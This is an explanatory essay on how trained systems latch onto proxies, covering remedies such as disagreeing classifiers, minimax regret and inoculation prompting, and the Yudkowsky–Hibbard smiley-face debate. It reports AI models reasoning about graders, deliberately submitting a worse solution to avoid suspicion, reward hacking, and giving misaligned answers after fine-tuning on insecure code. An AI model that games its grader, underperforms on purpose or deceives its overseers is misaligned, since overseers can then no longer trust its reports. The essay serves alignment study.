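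The researchers also checked the method on three models they had trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always favoured the party the model was trained to please. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained to reward-hack, which means getting a high score in ways its designers didn't intend. This version's grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second model, Kimi K2.5, had learned to reward-hack less strongly, and its gap changed far less.

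Meinke (2026) explains in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that reward-hacking and reward-seeking can occur separately. A simple game-playing program can exploit a flaw in its score without any concept of a score. A reward-seeking model might notice that it could rig the tests for its code, but write honest code, as its developers wanted, because it reasons that a grader would probably catch the rigging.

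Some models reason openly about graders. A late o3 checkpoint, asked for a random odd number, noticed a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". They chose their transcripts as striking examples, so these don't show how often such reasoning occurs. On evaluations designed to bring it out, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts.

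This is good evidence that one training run made a model more sensitive to its grader. It is weaker evidence about training in general, because the strength of the trend varied between evaluations and most public models also receive safety training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (4 December 2026), vigji tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One person did this work during a course, on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect.

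### Why variety may help the wrong rule

The usual remedy for a proxy such as "red" is more varied training, but this may also encourage reward-seeking. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, and seeking reward is one of these.

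Suppose a model has 1,000 practice sessions, divided equally among its tasks. A trick that works on only one task improves only when the model practises that task. A general strategy also improves when the model practises any other task, but each of those sessions helps only a tenth as much as a session on the original task.

| Number of tasks | Practice behind each special trick | Practice behind the general strategy, per task |
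|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 190 |
| 100 | 10 | 109 |

With one task, neither has an advantage. With a hundred, the general strategy has had about eleven times as much useful practice.

*Physics of RL*, an essay with an earlier, simpler model of the same process, describes when this leads to reward-seeking. Thinking about the grader has to help the model score better on average, and this skill has to carry over between tasks at least as well as the direct skills do. In simulations under these assumptions, enough variety made reward-seeking dominant even when it started out rare. The essay warns against taking the details seriously. For example, its model assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a reward-seeker with the same task, which is unlikely.

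A reader's comment on the essay points to a larger limitation. Arithmetic also carries over between tasks, though it has nothing to do with reward. Variety favours anything that works widely, including an understanding of what people want. "Real strawberry" works on red balls, unripe fruit and nearly everything else, so variety also favours it over "red". The labeller rule does better only on the ten plastic strawberries. How far variety favours approval over the intended concept therefore depends on how often the grader is wrong and how easily the system can predict those mistakes.

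The o3 results fit this prediction but don't test it, because they compare earlier and later stages of one run rather than narrower and broader training. The grader's approval is also only one possible target near the end of the chain. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks, much as pleasing the labeller differs from pressing the button.

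Adding the 200 red objects and 100 unripe strawberries lowered the "red" rule's score from 100% to 70% but left the labeller rule's score unchanged. Adding cups, keys and lemons wouldn't lower it either, as long as the same person labels them. Højmark and colleagues expect the same difficulty with reward-seeking, since a model that correctly anticipates its grader gets full reward, so training has nothing to penalise. To separate the labeller rule from "real strawberry", the trainers need cases that the labeller gets wrong and somebody else gets right, such as a plastic strawberry that a second inspector has cut open.

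## Methods for finding and removing the wrong feature

Trainers who suspect that their classifier has learned "red" can photograph a few red balls, label them "not a strawberry" and train it again. A handful of such counterexamples can outweigh a strong bias towards colour. The mistake is much harder to fix if nobody has thought of colour. In the article on inductive ambiguity, Yudkowsky sketches some ideas for this case. The system could draw a narrower boundary around the examples, or detect that they fit two concepts and prompt the user to choose the intended one. The trainers could also block the concept it has learned and see whether it can learn a different one.

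### Drawing a narrower boundary

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* uses numbers to introduce the first idea, the conservative concept, which is a simple rule that accepts as few things as possible. Somebody has a category in mind that includes 3, 5, 13 and 19 but not 4, 14 or 28. "All odd numbers" fits, and so does "prime numbers from 3 to 19", which is narrower because it covers only seven numbers. The list "3, 5, 13 and 19" is narrower still, but it isn't a simple rule and could never accept a new case.

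Four rules fit the strawberry pictures, and the conservative one accepts only things that are both red and strawberries. It rejects the red ball, even though training included no red balls and no warning about colour. It also wrongly rejects unripe strawberries.

A narrow rule rejects more real strawberries with each additional property that the training strawberries happen to share. Suppose they share ten, such as the green punnet and the shop's lighting, and each holds independently for 90% of strawberries elsewhere. A rule that requires all ten accepts only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of those strawberries. Preferring simpler rules should remove some of these conditions, but the data don't determine how much simplicity to give up for a narrower boundary.

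This trade-off can be worthwhile when a wrong acceptance is much worse than a wrong rejection, as with the AI that has to make a safe burrito. If its trainers show it a burrito with botulinum toxin as a negative example, it may still use ricin, and if they add a negative example with ricin, it may use a radioactive isotope. Staying close to the good burritos could exclude all of these without a list of poisons. The burritos themselves have to be similar, since a poisoned one can look identical in a picture.

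A reader's comment on the page suggests a training loss that counts false positives a hundred times as heavily as false negatives. This wouldn't help in the shop, where the colour rule produces no false positives. *Ambiguity Detection*, a blog post, instead proposes a penalty on the share of all possible inputs that the classifier accepts, whether or not they occur in the data. That share is hard to measure because there are far too many possible pictures to check, and a random sample of them would be uninformative. The post suggests some approximations but includes no experiments.

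Arbital also warns that a powerful search may find something dangerous inside even a narrow boundary.

### Noticing a second concept

A system could instead keep several rules that fit the data and ask a person whenever they give different answers. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a formal version called "Knows What It Knows" learning. For each new input, the learner either answers or declares the input ambiguous and is shown the correct label. It must keep every answer within a set margin of error without asking too often.

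The strawberry classifier would start with four rules. Two of them accept the first red ball and two reject it, so the classifier asks for the label, and the answer "no" eliminates the two that accept red balls. The remaining two rules classify the first unripe strawberry differently, so the classifier asks again, and the answer "yes" leaves only the strawberry rule. If we add the punnets, the training data lack six of the eight combinations, so six questions are enough to eliminate 63 of the 64 rules, provided the answers are correct.

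MIRI points out that this method works only for very simple sets of models and assumes that the right one is in the set. If every model in the set relies on colour, they may all classify the red ball as a strawberry, and the system won't flag it for a person to check.

Many systems instead choose their questions by looking for borderline cases of the concept they have already learned. Yudkowsky gives the example of a tank classifier that has learned to detect brightness. It might show the user random patterns of pixels at middling levels of brightness. The user, who has no idea what is going on, says that none of them are tanks. The system concludes that only very sunny pictures count, which makes its wrong concept more precise. A strawberry classifier could similarly ask about pink and orange patches, learn that only deep red counts, and still accept a deep red ball.

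The two-weight classifier shows how such a system can overlook the ball. After ten training steps, it gave the red ball a 96.9% probability of being a strawberry. A procedure that selects pictures with a probability near 50% for labelling would therefore skip the one picture that could correct the classifier. If the colour and shape numbers had been equally large, the ball would have had a probability of exactly 50%, and the procedure would have selected it early.

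*Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) found that asking about uncertain cases reduced the number of labels needed by up to a factor of five for pretrained models, which have already learned from a large general collection of data. Models without pretraining gained nothing or did worse. The pretrained models picked out informative examples, such as objects against unusual backgrounds. A linear classifier could also read the relevant attributes from them much more easily, which Tamkin and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation. If a model represents both colour and shape clearly, it can be uncertain about cases where they conflict, which may be why asking about uncertain cases sometimes works well.

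A system that notices every ambiguity may still ask about the trivial ones first. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines a system meant to learn what people value from labelled examples. It spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and the programmers lose interest before it asks whether happy-looking figures need to have brains.

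Trainers can check whether a second concept fits the data, without listing candidates, by blocking the first concept and seeing whether the network still gets all thousand pictures right. They could block colour by using black-and-white photographs, but they would also need a way to block a concept they haven't identified. Yudkowsky suggests another test, which is to generate random instances of the learned concept and check whether a program can distinguish them from the real positive examples. Random red things would include red cars and red squares, which a program could easily distinguish from strawberries. This would show that "red" leaves out something the positive examples have in common, though that might be the fruit or only the punnet.

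### Classifiers that disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, turned the search for a second concept into a working algorithm. It takes labelled pictures from the old setting and unlabelled ones from the new setting. One network has two or more output layers, called heads, which all receive the same internal features. With two heads, training minimises the sum of

- the error of each head on the labelled pictures,
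- λ₁ × the mutual information between the heads' answers on the unlabelled pictures,
- λ₂ × a penalty if a head's mix of answers on the unlabelled pictures is too lopsided.

The trainers choose the weights λ₁ and λ₂. Mutual information measures how much one answer reveals about the other, and is zero if the answers are statistically independent. Lee and colleagues use it instead of simply rewarding disagreement, because a head that always contradicted a colour head in the new setting would still depend on colour alone.

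Suppose the unlabelled pictures show the 1,000 objects from outside the shop. Half of the objects are red, so two colour heads have a mutual information of 1 bit. A colour head and a strawberry head have only about 0.12 bits, so training favours the second pair. If the unlabelled pictures came from the original shop, both pairs would have 1 bit, so training would not favour either pair.

People then label a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most and keep the head that gets more of them right. They may also discover a proxy they hadn't thought of, since a set of red balls and unripe strawberries makes it fairly obvious what the heads disagree about.

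Lee and colleagues tested the method on a version of the Waterbirds images in which the background always matched the bird during training. Accuracy on the worst group, the combination of bird and background that a classifier handled worst, was 82.4% for their method and 34.8% for an ordinary pair of separately trained classifiers. On a version of the paired digits and vehicles from the simplicity-bias experiments, their method scored over 75%, while several existing methods did no better than chance, and a single label was enough to pick the right head. The method did less well on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for a rival method when the researchers used group labels to tune both.

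*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that methods of this kind are very sensitive to the mix of unlabelled pictures, and that adding more heads doesn't solve the problem. A different mix of strawberries suggests one reason. Suppose the unlabelled pictures show 100 red strawberries, 400 unripe ones, 400 other red things and 100 things that are neither. The strawberry head and the colour head now disagree on most of the pictures, and their mutual information rises to 0.28 bits. A head that accepts the red strawberries, 250 of the unripe ones and 150 of the other red things would be independent of colour. If the network can learn such an odd rule, it scores better on the objective than the strawberry rule does.

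Stuart Armstrong and colleagues applied the same idea to an agent in *CoinRun*. After ordinary training with the coin at the right-hand end, their agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving rewards. Their algorithm compared these levels with the training levels and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could then give the agent a single bit of information by choosing between two pictures, one for each candidate.

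| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that keeps moving right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| Agent that pursues the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| Agent that pursues the candidate a person chose | 71.70% |

The agent improves substantially and now turns back for coins it has passed. But the algorithm is proprietary, so others can't easily examine it, and the paper tests it on only one game.

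### Using data from several places

A proxy may be more reliable in some places than in others. Invariant risk minimisation tries to exploit this. The trainers divide the data into environments, such as different shops, and the method looks for a way of representing the pictures that allows the same classifier to be the best one in every environment. If Φ is the representation, w is the classifier that uses it and Rₑ is the error in environment e, the objective is to

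minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), where w must be the best classifier on Φ in each environment e.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) tests this on handwritten digits coloured red or green, where the task is to separate 0–4 from 5–9. *Fishr* (2021) uses the same test and gives the exact figures. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape alone gives 75% accuracy. Colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test data.

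| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training favours colour because it scores better than shape in both training environments. The method should instead choose shape, because the reliability of colour varies between them. This requires environments in which that reliability differs. Two shops that sell strawberries and no other red things would not help, because colour would be perfectly reliable in both. One of them would also have to sell another red thing, such as tomatoes.

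Even with suitable environments, the method can fail in practice. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran the original code on a different set of coloured digits, divided into environments in two different ways, and the method did no better than ordinary training with either division. Turning the pictures grey worked perfectly, but people can only do that if they already know that colour is the problem. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reversed the roles, making colour the stable feature and the digit the misleading one. One of the standard algorithm's failures was clearest in this version, so its success may depend partly on which feature is stable.

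Worst-group training requires more detailed information, since the trainers have to sort the examples into groups. If L_g is the average loss in group g, the objective is to

minimise the largest L_g over all groups g.

Suppose the training data contain 480 red strawberries, 20 unripe strawberries, 20 red balls and 480 leaves. The colour rule is right about 96% of the pictures, so a model trained in the ordinary way may well learn it. But the rule gets every red ball and every unripe strawberry wrong, so its accuracy on the worst group is 0%.

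A large network can get around this by using colour for most of the pictures and memorising the 40 exceptions, which brings the loss in every group close to zero without making the network any better on new red balls. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that worst-group training failed with large networks for this reason. When they also stopped training early or used an unusually strong penalty on large weights, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also warns that if one group has many wrong labels, the network may overfit to them.

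None of this helps if the training set has no pictures of red balls or unripe strawberries, as with the original thousand. Worst-group training was one of the methods that did no better than chance when Lee and colleagues tested it on digits and vehicles that always matched.

### Searching for the worst room

When a robot trains in a simulator, a program can look for counterexamples during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies a method based on regret, which is the best return any agent could expect in a level minus the return this agent can expect. In symbols, for a policy π (the agent's way of choosing actions) and a level θ,

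regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where V is the expected return. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. In practice, one program, called the adversary, keeps selecting levels where the agent's regret seems high, and the agent trains on those.

The red-fetching robot earned −5 on average from ten deliveries in the room with 10 strawberries and 30 red balls. A robot that fetched only strawberries would have earned 10, so the regret is 15. The regret is zero in the original training room. If 1% of the training rooms contain the red balls, the average regret is only 0.15, or 1.5% of the full reward. Ordinary training could easily stop with the robot still fetching red things. The adversary would instead keep sending it to the rooms with the red balls.

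The adversary chooses levels with high regret instead of low reward because on some levels, such as an empty room, no robot can earn any reward. An adversary that minimised reward might keep choosing the empty room, where the robot can't learn anything. Regret there is zero, so an adversary that seeks high regret avoids it.

The paper scales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and assumes that training may stop once a policy is within ε of the best possible score. It proves that under ordinary training, a policy that always pursues the proxy can pass if the share of levels that distinguish the true goal from the proxy is no more than ε. It also proves that under minimax regret, any policy that passes is within ε of the best possible return on every mix of the available levels.

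The experiments mostly agree with this. In the maze where the cheese is usually in the corner, ordinary training went wrong until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods succeeded when only 1% did. They had more trouble with keys and chests, where one of them did worse than ordinary training. That method estimated the best possible return in a level from the highest return the agent had ever achieved there. Agents rarely achieve a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so the method underestimated regret in the levels that mattered.

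An adversary that can only choose from levels the simulator generates can't use a kind of level that never appears. An adversary that could edit levels to separate the proxy from the intended goal prevented the failure even when none of the original training levels did so. Nobody has to identify the proxy, but the simulator must be able to produce a red ball, and the reward must be correct when it does. If the reward counts plastic strawberries as real ones, a robot that fetches them will have zero regret.

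### Changing what a language model learns

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) studied a language model in a situation very similar to the strawberry example. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained the finished model further) on answers to short maths questions. Every answer was in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. They then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each example, and removed the instruction for testing. The new model answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, the model wrote in Spanish with almost no capitals.

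Their explanation is that the instruction already makes Spanish likely, so changing the model's general behaviour would do little to reduce the training loss. Similarly, the two-weight classifier could reduce its loss only slightly by using shape once it was using colour. Here the trainers deliberately choose which trait receives little training signal.

But the method probably wouldn't fix the strawberry classifier. A model can learn the language of an answer without the capitals, or the reverse, because they are separate parts of the answer, but the label "strawberry" has only one part. If the classifier were instructed to call every red thing a strawberry, following the instruction would already give it all thousand labels, so it would learn little about strawberries from the training either.

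Tan and colleagues also used inoculation against emergent misalignment. This occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this in three settings. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention the unwanted behaviour had no such effect, so trainers need some idea of what they want to prevent. The description can be vague, though. When a hidden trigger in the user's message set off the bad behaviour, an instruction that mentioned only "an unusual token" weakened it.

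Later studies found that prompts can often still elicit the unwanted trait. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models without inoculation gave misaligned answers 11% of the time. One inoculation prompt lowered this to 6%. Another lowered it to 2%, but the rate rose to 13% under some test prompts. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which uses a related method, measured misalignment rose from 0.21 to 0.51 when the test prompt mentioned a quarantine, a cue that resembled the training prompts.

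*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the trait returned most strongly under prompts that put the model in an internal state similar to its state during inoculated training. Similarity in wording predicted its return less well. This makes it hard to list the dangerous prompts in advance, although the study covers only two behaviours in one family of models.

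Inoculation also depends on the original model showing the trait when asked. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), prompts that bring out the trait more strongly tend to inoculate better, but prompts for harmful behaviour often fail to bring it out, perhaps because the model refuses.

Newer variants seem to reduce some of these problems. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) compared inoculation with a stratified version, which doesn't inoculate all the examples. The unwanted trait leaked less into other contexts with the stratified version in all 36 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 33 of them. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the instruction with an invented word. Its results for one model, Qwen, on a task about sports show how much the variants differ:

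| Method | Leakage of the unwanted trait (0–1) | Retention of the wanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 0.887 | 89.7% |
| Ordinary inoculation | 0.285 | 19.3% |
| Stratified inoculation | 0.137 | 96.2% |
| Invented word | 0.119 | 98.5% |

Ordinary inoculation suppressed the unwanted trait here but also removed most of what the trainers wanted the model to learn.

Trainers can also intervene inside the model. Tan and colleagues mention work by Casademunt and colleagues (2025) as an example of changing a model's internal activity during fine-tuning. One way is to remove a concept's direction. If h is the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at some point, and v is a direction of length 1 that stands for the unwanted concept, the trainers replace h with

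h − (v · h)v.

This removes the part of h that lies along v, so the model can't use it to fit the training data. In the two-weight classifier, removing the colour direction sets the colour number to zero. Training then has to rely on shape, and after ten steps the classifier rejects the red ball with a score of −0.96.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had a language model with 14 billion parameters read identical answers twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once as carefully cautious. Nadaf used the differences in the model's activity to find the directions to remove. Removing them throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Editing the model's weights after fine-tuning didn't get rid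 of the misalignment.

This is strong evidence that those directions matter in that model, but the intervention also kept the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. Similarly, if a strawberry classifier's internal representations of "red" and "strawberry" overlapped, removing one would damage the other.

### When nobody has thought of the proxy

The methods differ in what people have to supply:

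| Method | What people supply | Do they need to know the proxy? |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative boundary | Good examples | No |
| Asking when rules disagree | A set of rules that includes the right one, and answers | No |
| Disagreeing classifiers | Unlabelled cases from the new setting, and a few labels | No |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Environments in which the proxy's reliability varies | Not necessarily |
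| Worst-group training | Groups that include counterexamples | Usually |
| Minimax regret | A simulator that can produce counterexamples, and a correct reward | No |
| Concept removal | A way to find the concept's direction | Yes |
| Inoculation prompting | A description of the unwanted trait | At least roughly |

People who know the proxy can often fix the problem by varying it in the training data. The blog post *Broadening the training set for alignment* gives the example of a network that learns to recognise forks. If it trains only on forks with three to five tines, it is quite likely to get forks with two or six wrong. Adding forks with other numbers of tines would fix this, but somebody has to realise that the number of tines matters. Varying only the lighting and the material would not help.

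Disagreeing classifiers, minimax regret and questions about conflicting rules can all expose a proxy that nobody has thought of, but only if a case that reveals it turns up. The red ball has to be among the unlabelled pictures, in the simulator or in front of the working system, respectively. Invariant risk minimisation may also expose such a proxy if one of the shops happens to sell tomatoes.

A system with a conservative boundary can reject the first red ball it sees, but it also rejects many good strawberries. Arbital suggests using such a boundary to flag unusual cases for a person to check. If the system flagged an unripe strawberry, the person would label it "strawberry", and the system could widen its boundary to include it.

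## Whether a more capable system avoids the mistake

Most of these remedies need a person or a program to come up with a red ball. A natural objection is that a clever enough system wouldn't need one. People can guess from the thousand pictures that the trainers mean strawberries, so a system at least as intelligent as people should be able to as well. Yudkowsky argued about this in June 2006 with Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, although their example was smiles.

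### Smiling people and tiny smiley faces

In a 2001 article, Hibbard proposed giving intelligent machines an innate love of people. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more powerful ones as fixed values, so that human happiness reinforced the machines' behaviour. Yudkowsky quoted the proposal in a draft book chapter, next to the tank story. He asked whether such a machine, once it had the power, would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

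Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to Yudkowsky and several mailing lists, objected that this assumed a poor implementation. He argued that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than people, engineers will also be able to build a system that recognises human expressions better than people do and would not mistake tiny smiley faces for human ones. He had also never proposed using a network like the Army's. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, then accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by assuming that the machine is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but can't tell a smiley face from a human one. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later essay, describes this reply as probably the majority opinion among lay people.

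Yudkowsky gives the fullest answer in *Magical Categories*, the 2008 essay that also contains the tank story. He agrees that a superintelligence could tell the two pictures apart, but almost any program could do that by comparing their pixels. However, a program can't determine from the picture alone whether the smiley face counts as a "smile", because that depends on what somebody wants the word to cover.

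His example has eleven labelled items. Three smiles are positive, and the frowns, cats, boat and car are negative. The system later receives a fourth smile, some galaxies and two molecular smiley faces. At least two rules fit all eleven labels but sort the new items differently. One accepts only the fourth smile, and the other also accepts the molecular smiley faces.

As with the strawberries and their punnets, adding a few properties allows many more rules. Yudkowsky gives the example of black-and-white pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pictures, and 2 to the power of that number ways to sort them into positive and negative. Without some inductive bias, a learner would need a label for every possible picture.

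The count doesn't show that this bias will be a bad one, since no learner picks at random from all the possible rules.

Yudkowsky's emails contain two further arguments that intelligence alone won't help. He first argued that a network the size of a galaxy, trained on the Army's photographs, could have learned exactly the same thing. The result looks foolish only to someone who has tanks in mind. There is no separate AI that reviews the code and rejects it if it does the wrong thing, because the AI *is* the code. Six days later, Yudkowsky reversed the tank story. Suppose the researchers had wanted to sort sunny days from cloudy ones, used the same photographs and labels with a slightly different learning method, and got a tank detector. They would have thought that network stupid too, for failing to notice the weather.

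Hibbard replied that people agree widely about how to classify things, which is how they know what others mean. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn to classify as people do if it is rewarded for agreeing with them when it learns classifications. He granted that some cases are ambiguous, but said that hardly anyone would call a molecular smiley face a human. He also complained that Yudkowsky kept attributing one kind of algorithm to him, when reinforcement learning is a general framework that fits many algorithms and probably the human brain.

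This argument is better than the charge of contradiction because it includes a source for the missing information. But it depends on a condition about reward, not on intelligence alone. It also makes human agreement the target, which brings back the problem of the labeller and the button. Yudkowsky illustrates this problem with a galaxy full of tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!"

Yudkowsky also doubts that existing agreement extends to new kinds of cases. He uses the example of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to end her life support. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine what to do about her. Nobody then was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case would not have affected how anyone labelled the pictures. He thinks people overlook this because they don't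 notice that they are using their values when they decide such borderline cases.

Learning the right concept might still not be enough. Suppose Hibbard's machine learned exactly which facial expressions people call smiles. While it was weak, it could produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers, but if it became superintelligent, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. This failure differs from mistaking a red ball for a strawberry because the machine has learned the concept its trainers chose, but that concept is a bad goal.

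Hibbard eventually came close to Yudkowsky's view on this second problem. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted that an AI built on his idea would increase its reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He still considered the smiley-face argument mistaken, but now called it moot.

### Knowing the difference and acting on it

The dispute mixes two questions: whether a system can tell a strawberry from a red ball, and which of them its training makes it pursue. Even the fetching robot may be able to tell them apart and still bring back both. To handle both well, it has to grip a strawberry, which bruises, differently from a ball, which rolls, so something inside it must register which one it is holding. But if its training room never contained a red ball, its reward never depended on using that distinction to choose a target.

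Making such a robot more intelligent would improve its grip and its knowledge of fruit, but wouldn't automatically change what it fetches. A contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) connects this to Hume's law, the principle that statements about what is don't by themselves imply what anyone ought to do. If this is right, very capable agents can in principle have almost any goal, so intelligence alone doesn't rule out the smiley faces.

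The same distinction came up in the comments under Yudkowsky's Arbital page on ambiguous inductions. One commenter thought that a "moderately sophisticated reasoner" could infer what was happening with the tanks. For example, it could predict what a person would say when shown two proposed labels for an unfamiliar picture. Since the system could already work out the answer, the problem would be its motivation. The commenter's first instinct was to build systems that respect people's preferences about how the systems compute, including when to stop and ask.

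Some copies of the page omit the commenters' names. The archived version, Arbital's *inductive ambiguity*, attributes this comment to Paul Christiano, who also proposed the burrito judge, but it lacks the replies. In the first reply, the commenter, probably Yudkowsky, objects that the system may be using induction to learn what a "user" is, or what it means for one to "want" something. In that case, it can't treat those ideas as settled each time it faces an ambiguity. In the second reply, which reads like Christiano's, the commenter agrees and writes that easy inferences can guide harder ones, but that somebody has to think carefully about how this bootstrapping works and how far to trust the lowest level.

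To find out what its trainers meant, the strawberry classifier would have to infer who its trainers are, which of their actions express a wish, and what counts as an answer. It could get any of these slightly wrong, as it did with "strawberry". If it has to make five such inferences and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. But a mistake in one inference may be detectable from another, so a system that checks its inferences against each other could do better.

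### A system that has already read about strawberries

In 2006 and 2008, both sides were mostly imagining a system that starts with little knowledge and learns "smile" from labelled examples. Developers of language models instead pretrain the model to predict a vast amount of human text, then fine-tune it for the behaviour they want. By the time anyone shows it labelled strawberries, it has already trained on recipes, botany and children's books. It can explain that an unripe strawberry is still a strawberry and that a red ball isn't one.

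Fine-tuning such a model is more like indicating which of its existing concepts to use than teaching it a new one. In terms of Bayes's theorem, pretraining changes the prior odds, and the pictures from the shop leave those odds unchanged. If pretraining had made the odds 50 to 1 in favour of "strawberry", the trainers would most likely get the concept they wanted even with no red balls in the training data.

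There are decent reasons to expect pretraining to move the odds this way. People write about things in the categories they care about, and they rarely sort groceries by colour alone. Goodman preferred hypotheses whose words people had often used in predictions, and a model that learns from human text picks up those habits. Trainers can also write "strawberry" in the instructions, which gives the model information that no set of pictures from the shop contains. The expectation also fits Tamkin and colleagues' finding that pretrained image models picked out informative examples when unpretrained ones did not.

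Some of *Magical Categories* has aged badly. Yudkowsky mocked the idea of making a chess program by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves. Neural networks trained on the written moves of games have since learned to play chess, and Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, uses a neural network to evaluate positions. He also thought that induction from human-labelled examples alone could not convey a category like "good". Language models now classify a wide range of unfamiliar cases much as people would, and they learned most of this by predicting what people write. This is closer to what Hibbard expected when he appealed to human consensus.

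If asked, a language model will also answer that a molecular smiley face is not a happy person. Some people think this refutes Yudkowsky. Others reply that a system aimed only at high ratings would give the same answer, because human raters would like it. The answer is good evidence that the model can distinguish the two, but much weaker evidence about what it would do with the power to act on a galaxy, since the answer would be the same whether the model aimed at human happiness or at ratings.

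### Red objects and purple ones

Cotra suggested a test that separates having a concept from using it. The test appears in the *Appendices* to Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, which are on Holden Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes.

Researchers would first show that a pretrained model can recognise red, for example by having it correctly predict the colours of stop signs and strawberries. Next, they would describe a reinforcement-learning procedure that ought to make the model use this ability, such as rewarding it each time it approaches a red object. They would then predict that the model will do something else. In Cotra's example, it will approach purple objects because "seek purple objects" is more natural for gradient descent. Finally, they would run the training and confirm the prediction.

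Many such results, in different areas, would make Cotra *less* worried about AI takeover. Her main fear is that a capable model will learn whatever behaviour gets the most reward, including deceiving the people who give the reward. A model that went for purple would get less reward than it could have. If researchers could reliably predict such failures, they would understand one way gradient descent consistently fails to find the most rewarded behaviour, and they might then expect it not to find deception either. Cotra expects most people, including those more optimistic than she is, to think such results would be very hard to produce.

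The strawberry classifier earns full reward in the shop by detecting red, so training doesn't discourage this. The purple-seeker, by contrast, loses reward from the beginning when it approaches purple. Showing that a model learned the wrong one of two equally rewarded concepts would therefore not pass Cotra's test.

Among the older results, the simplicity-bias experiments come closest. Their networks lost accuracy fairly predictably because they relied on the simple feature. But those networks had no pretraining, and nobody had shown beforehand that they could already recognise the complex features, a demonstration that Cotra's first step requires. She also cautions that she could learn little from experiments on the models of the time, because those models lacked the creativity and self-knowledge to exploit their training deliberately.

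### Bad code and bad character

The more surprising results with language models concern tasks that a model learns well. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. The misaligned answers included claims that AI should enslave people and dangerous suggestions for a bored user. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

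We can describe this with the same kind of table as the strawberries. All the training examples are in the first column, and the second is empty:

| Rule | Requests for code | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Write insecure code | insecure code | normal answers |
| Be malicious | insecure code | malicious answers |

Both rules fit the training data. People who wanted a model that writes insecure code would presumably have meant the first. The model partly learned the second, but it still gave acceptable answers most of the time.

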